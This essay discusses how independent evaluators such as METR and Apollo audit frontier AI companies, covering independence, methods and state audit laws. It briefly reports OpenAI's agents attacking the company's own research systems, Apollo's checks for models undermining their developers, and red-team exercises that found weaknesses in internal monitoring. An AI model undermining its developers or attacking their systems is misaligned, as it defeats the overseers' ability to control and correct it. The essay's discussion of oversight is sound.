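An evaluator with access to a company's systems may still learn very little, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators need expertise in the system they are examining, and that nobody can compare their results if they use different methods.

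METR's work at Anthropic supports this. In its main analysis of the benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the interval reflected only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumptions of the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So with the same data and access, one competent team might have reported that the pace of progress had barely changed and another that it had nearly tripled.

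The remedy is to publish the methods and let others try the alternatives. Access is still just as necessary, because without the internal data nobody outside could have known that the answer depended so much on the assumptions.

Although the companies don't make checkable claims, Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should still work with them. Evaluators should act more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Then competing companies could learn from one another's failures, and scientists with no stake in the industry could help set standards. Readers could also tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do from a verdict alone.

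OpenAI's agreement with Apollo partly addresses the complaint about claims. Apollo will assess the claims that training gave the model no incentive to undermine its developers, that hard tests fail to provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The third claim is the easiest to disprove, since one example would be enough, but the result depends on what counts as undermining developers. OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own research systems in July, and Apollo will have to decide whether that qualifies.

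Cotra's standard of open evidence is harder to reconcile with the Anthropic case. The company removed most of the best evidence, so the public again has to rely on the evaluators' judgement.

The accounting scholar Michael Power studied the spread of auditing through British public life and argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals that reassure people without telling them much. Auditors often find the work itself too difficult to judge, so they check the systems that are supposed to control it. Organisations respond by producing whatever is easy to check, such as a file of signed exceptions. An AI company can make this even easier by writing its own minimum standards, as the White House accord allows.

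The best protection against audits becoming a ritual is a test that the company can fail. In March a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and also found weaknesses. Such exercises are hard to dismiss as rituals because they produce a list of vulnerabilities that somebody has to fix. Power's warning applies more to the annual reviews that may follow, if they become routine and nobody expects them to find anything.

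*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because the evaluator is too close to the company, has too few people and has only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking.

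METR can point to some evidence of its independence. It takes no fee from Anthropic, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not need the companies' money. It has also published criticism of Anthropic. It released two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, the second because Anthropic was going to revise the report (METR, 2026).

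Job prospects can also compromise an evaluator's independence. During the assessment at Anthropic, a member of METR's team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. US law is stricter with accountants. If a member of an audit team becomes chief executive or head of finance at a company the team audited, the audit firm must generally wait a year before auditing that company again. Evaluators and AI companies recruit from the same small group of specialists, so a similar rule would make hiring harder, but without one, any evaluator may be assessing a future employer.

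The objection about authority has no good answer under the present arrangements. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. But Anthropic can currently ask METR to leave, choose the topics of an inspection and strike out parts of METR's findings, and a bank can do none of these things to its supervisor.

### Audits that a company cannot refuse

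Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Unlike participants in METR's pilot, companies covered by the law cannot quietly withdraw from the process.

A legal duty can give auditors access without ensuring that they do a good audit. Enron, for example, was legally required to have its accounts audited, but the audits were poor. Rapid progress in AI also makes annual audits harder. METR's main estimate implies that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they once did in two. If that pace continued, each annual audit would have to cover about as much progress as used to take two years.

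Somebody also has to judge the auditors. Other evaluators can repeat an audit if they get the same access, which is one practical reason for the Forum to want several evaluators. Common terms for the strength of an audit would also help. AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels describe how much confidence a conclusion deserves, which is more useful to most readers than knowing whether the evaluator had grey-box or white-box access.

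A scale of audit levels can mislead if a company advertises that it passed an audit but gives the level only in a footnote. Someone must also verify that the auditor did the work the level requires. The companies under audit should not do this check, and evaluators who compete with the auditor for contracts are not ideal either.

Accounting had the same problem. In 2002, after Enron, the US Congress created a board to inspect audit firms and barred the firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A public inspector of evaluators would be a useful part of any such plan, because the inspector could have the legal right to see what the public cannot. For METR's November report, an inspector could have read the evidence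 that Anthropic removed and told the public whether METR's conclusions followed from it.
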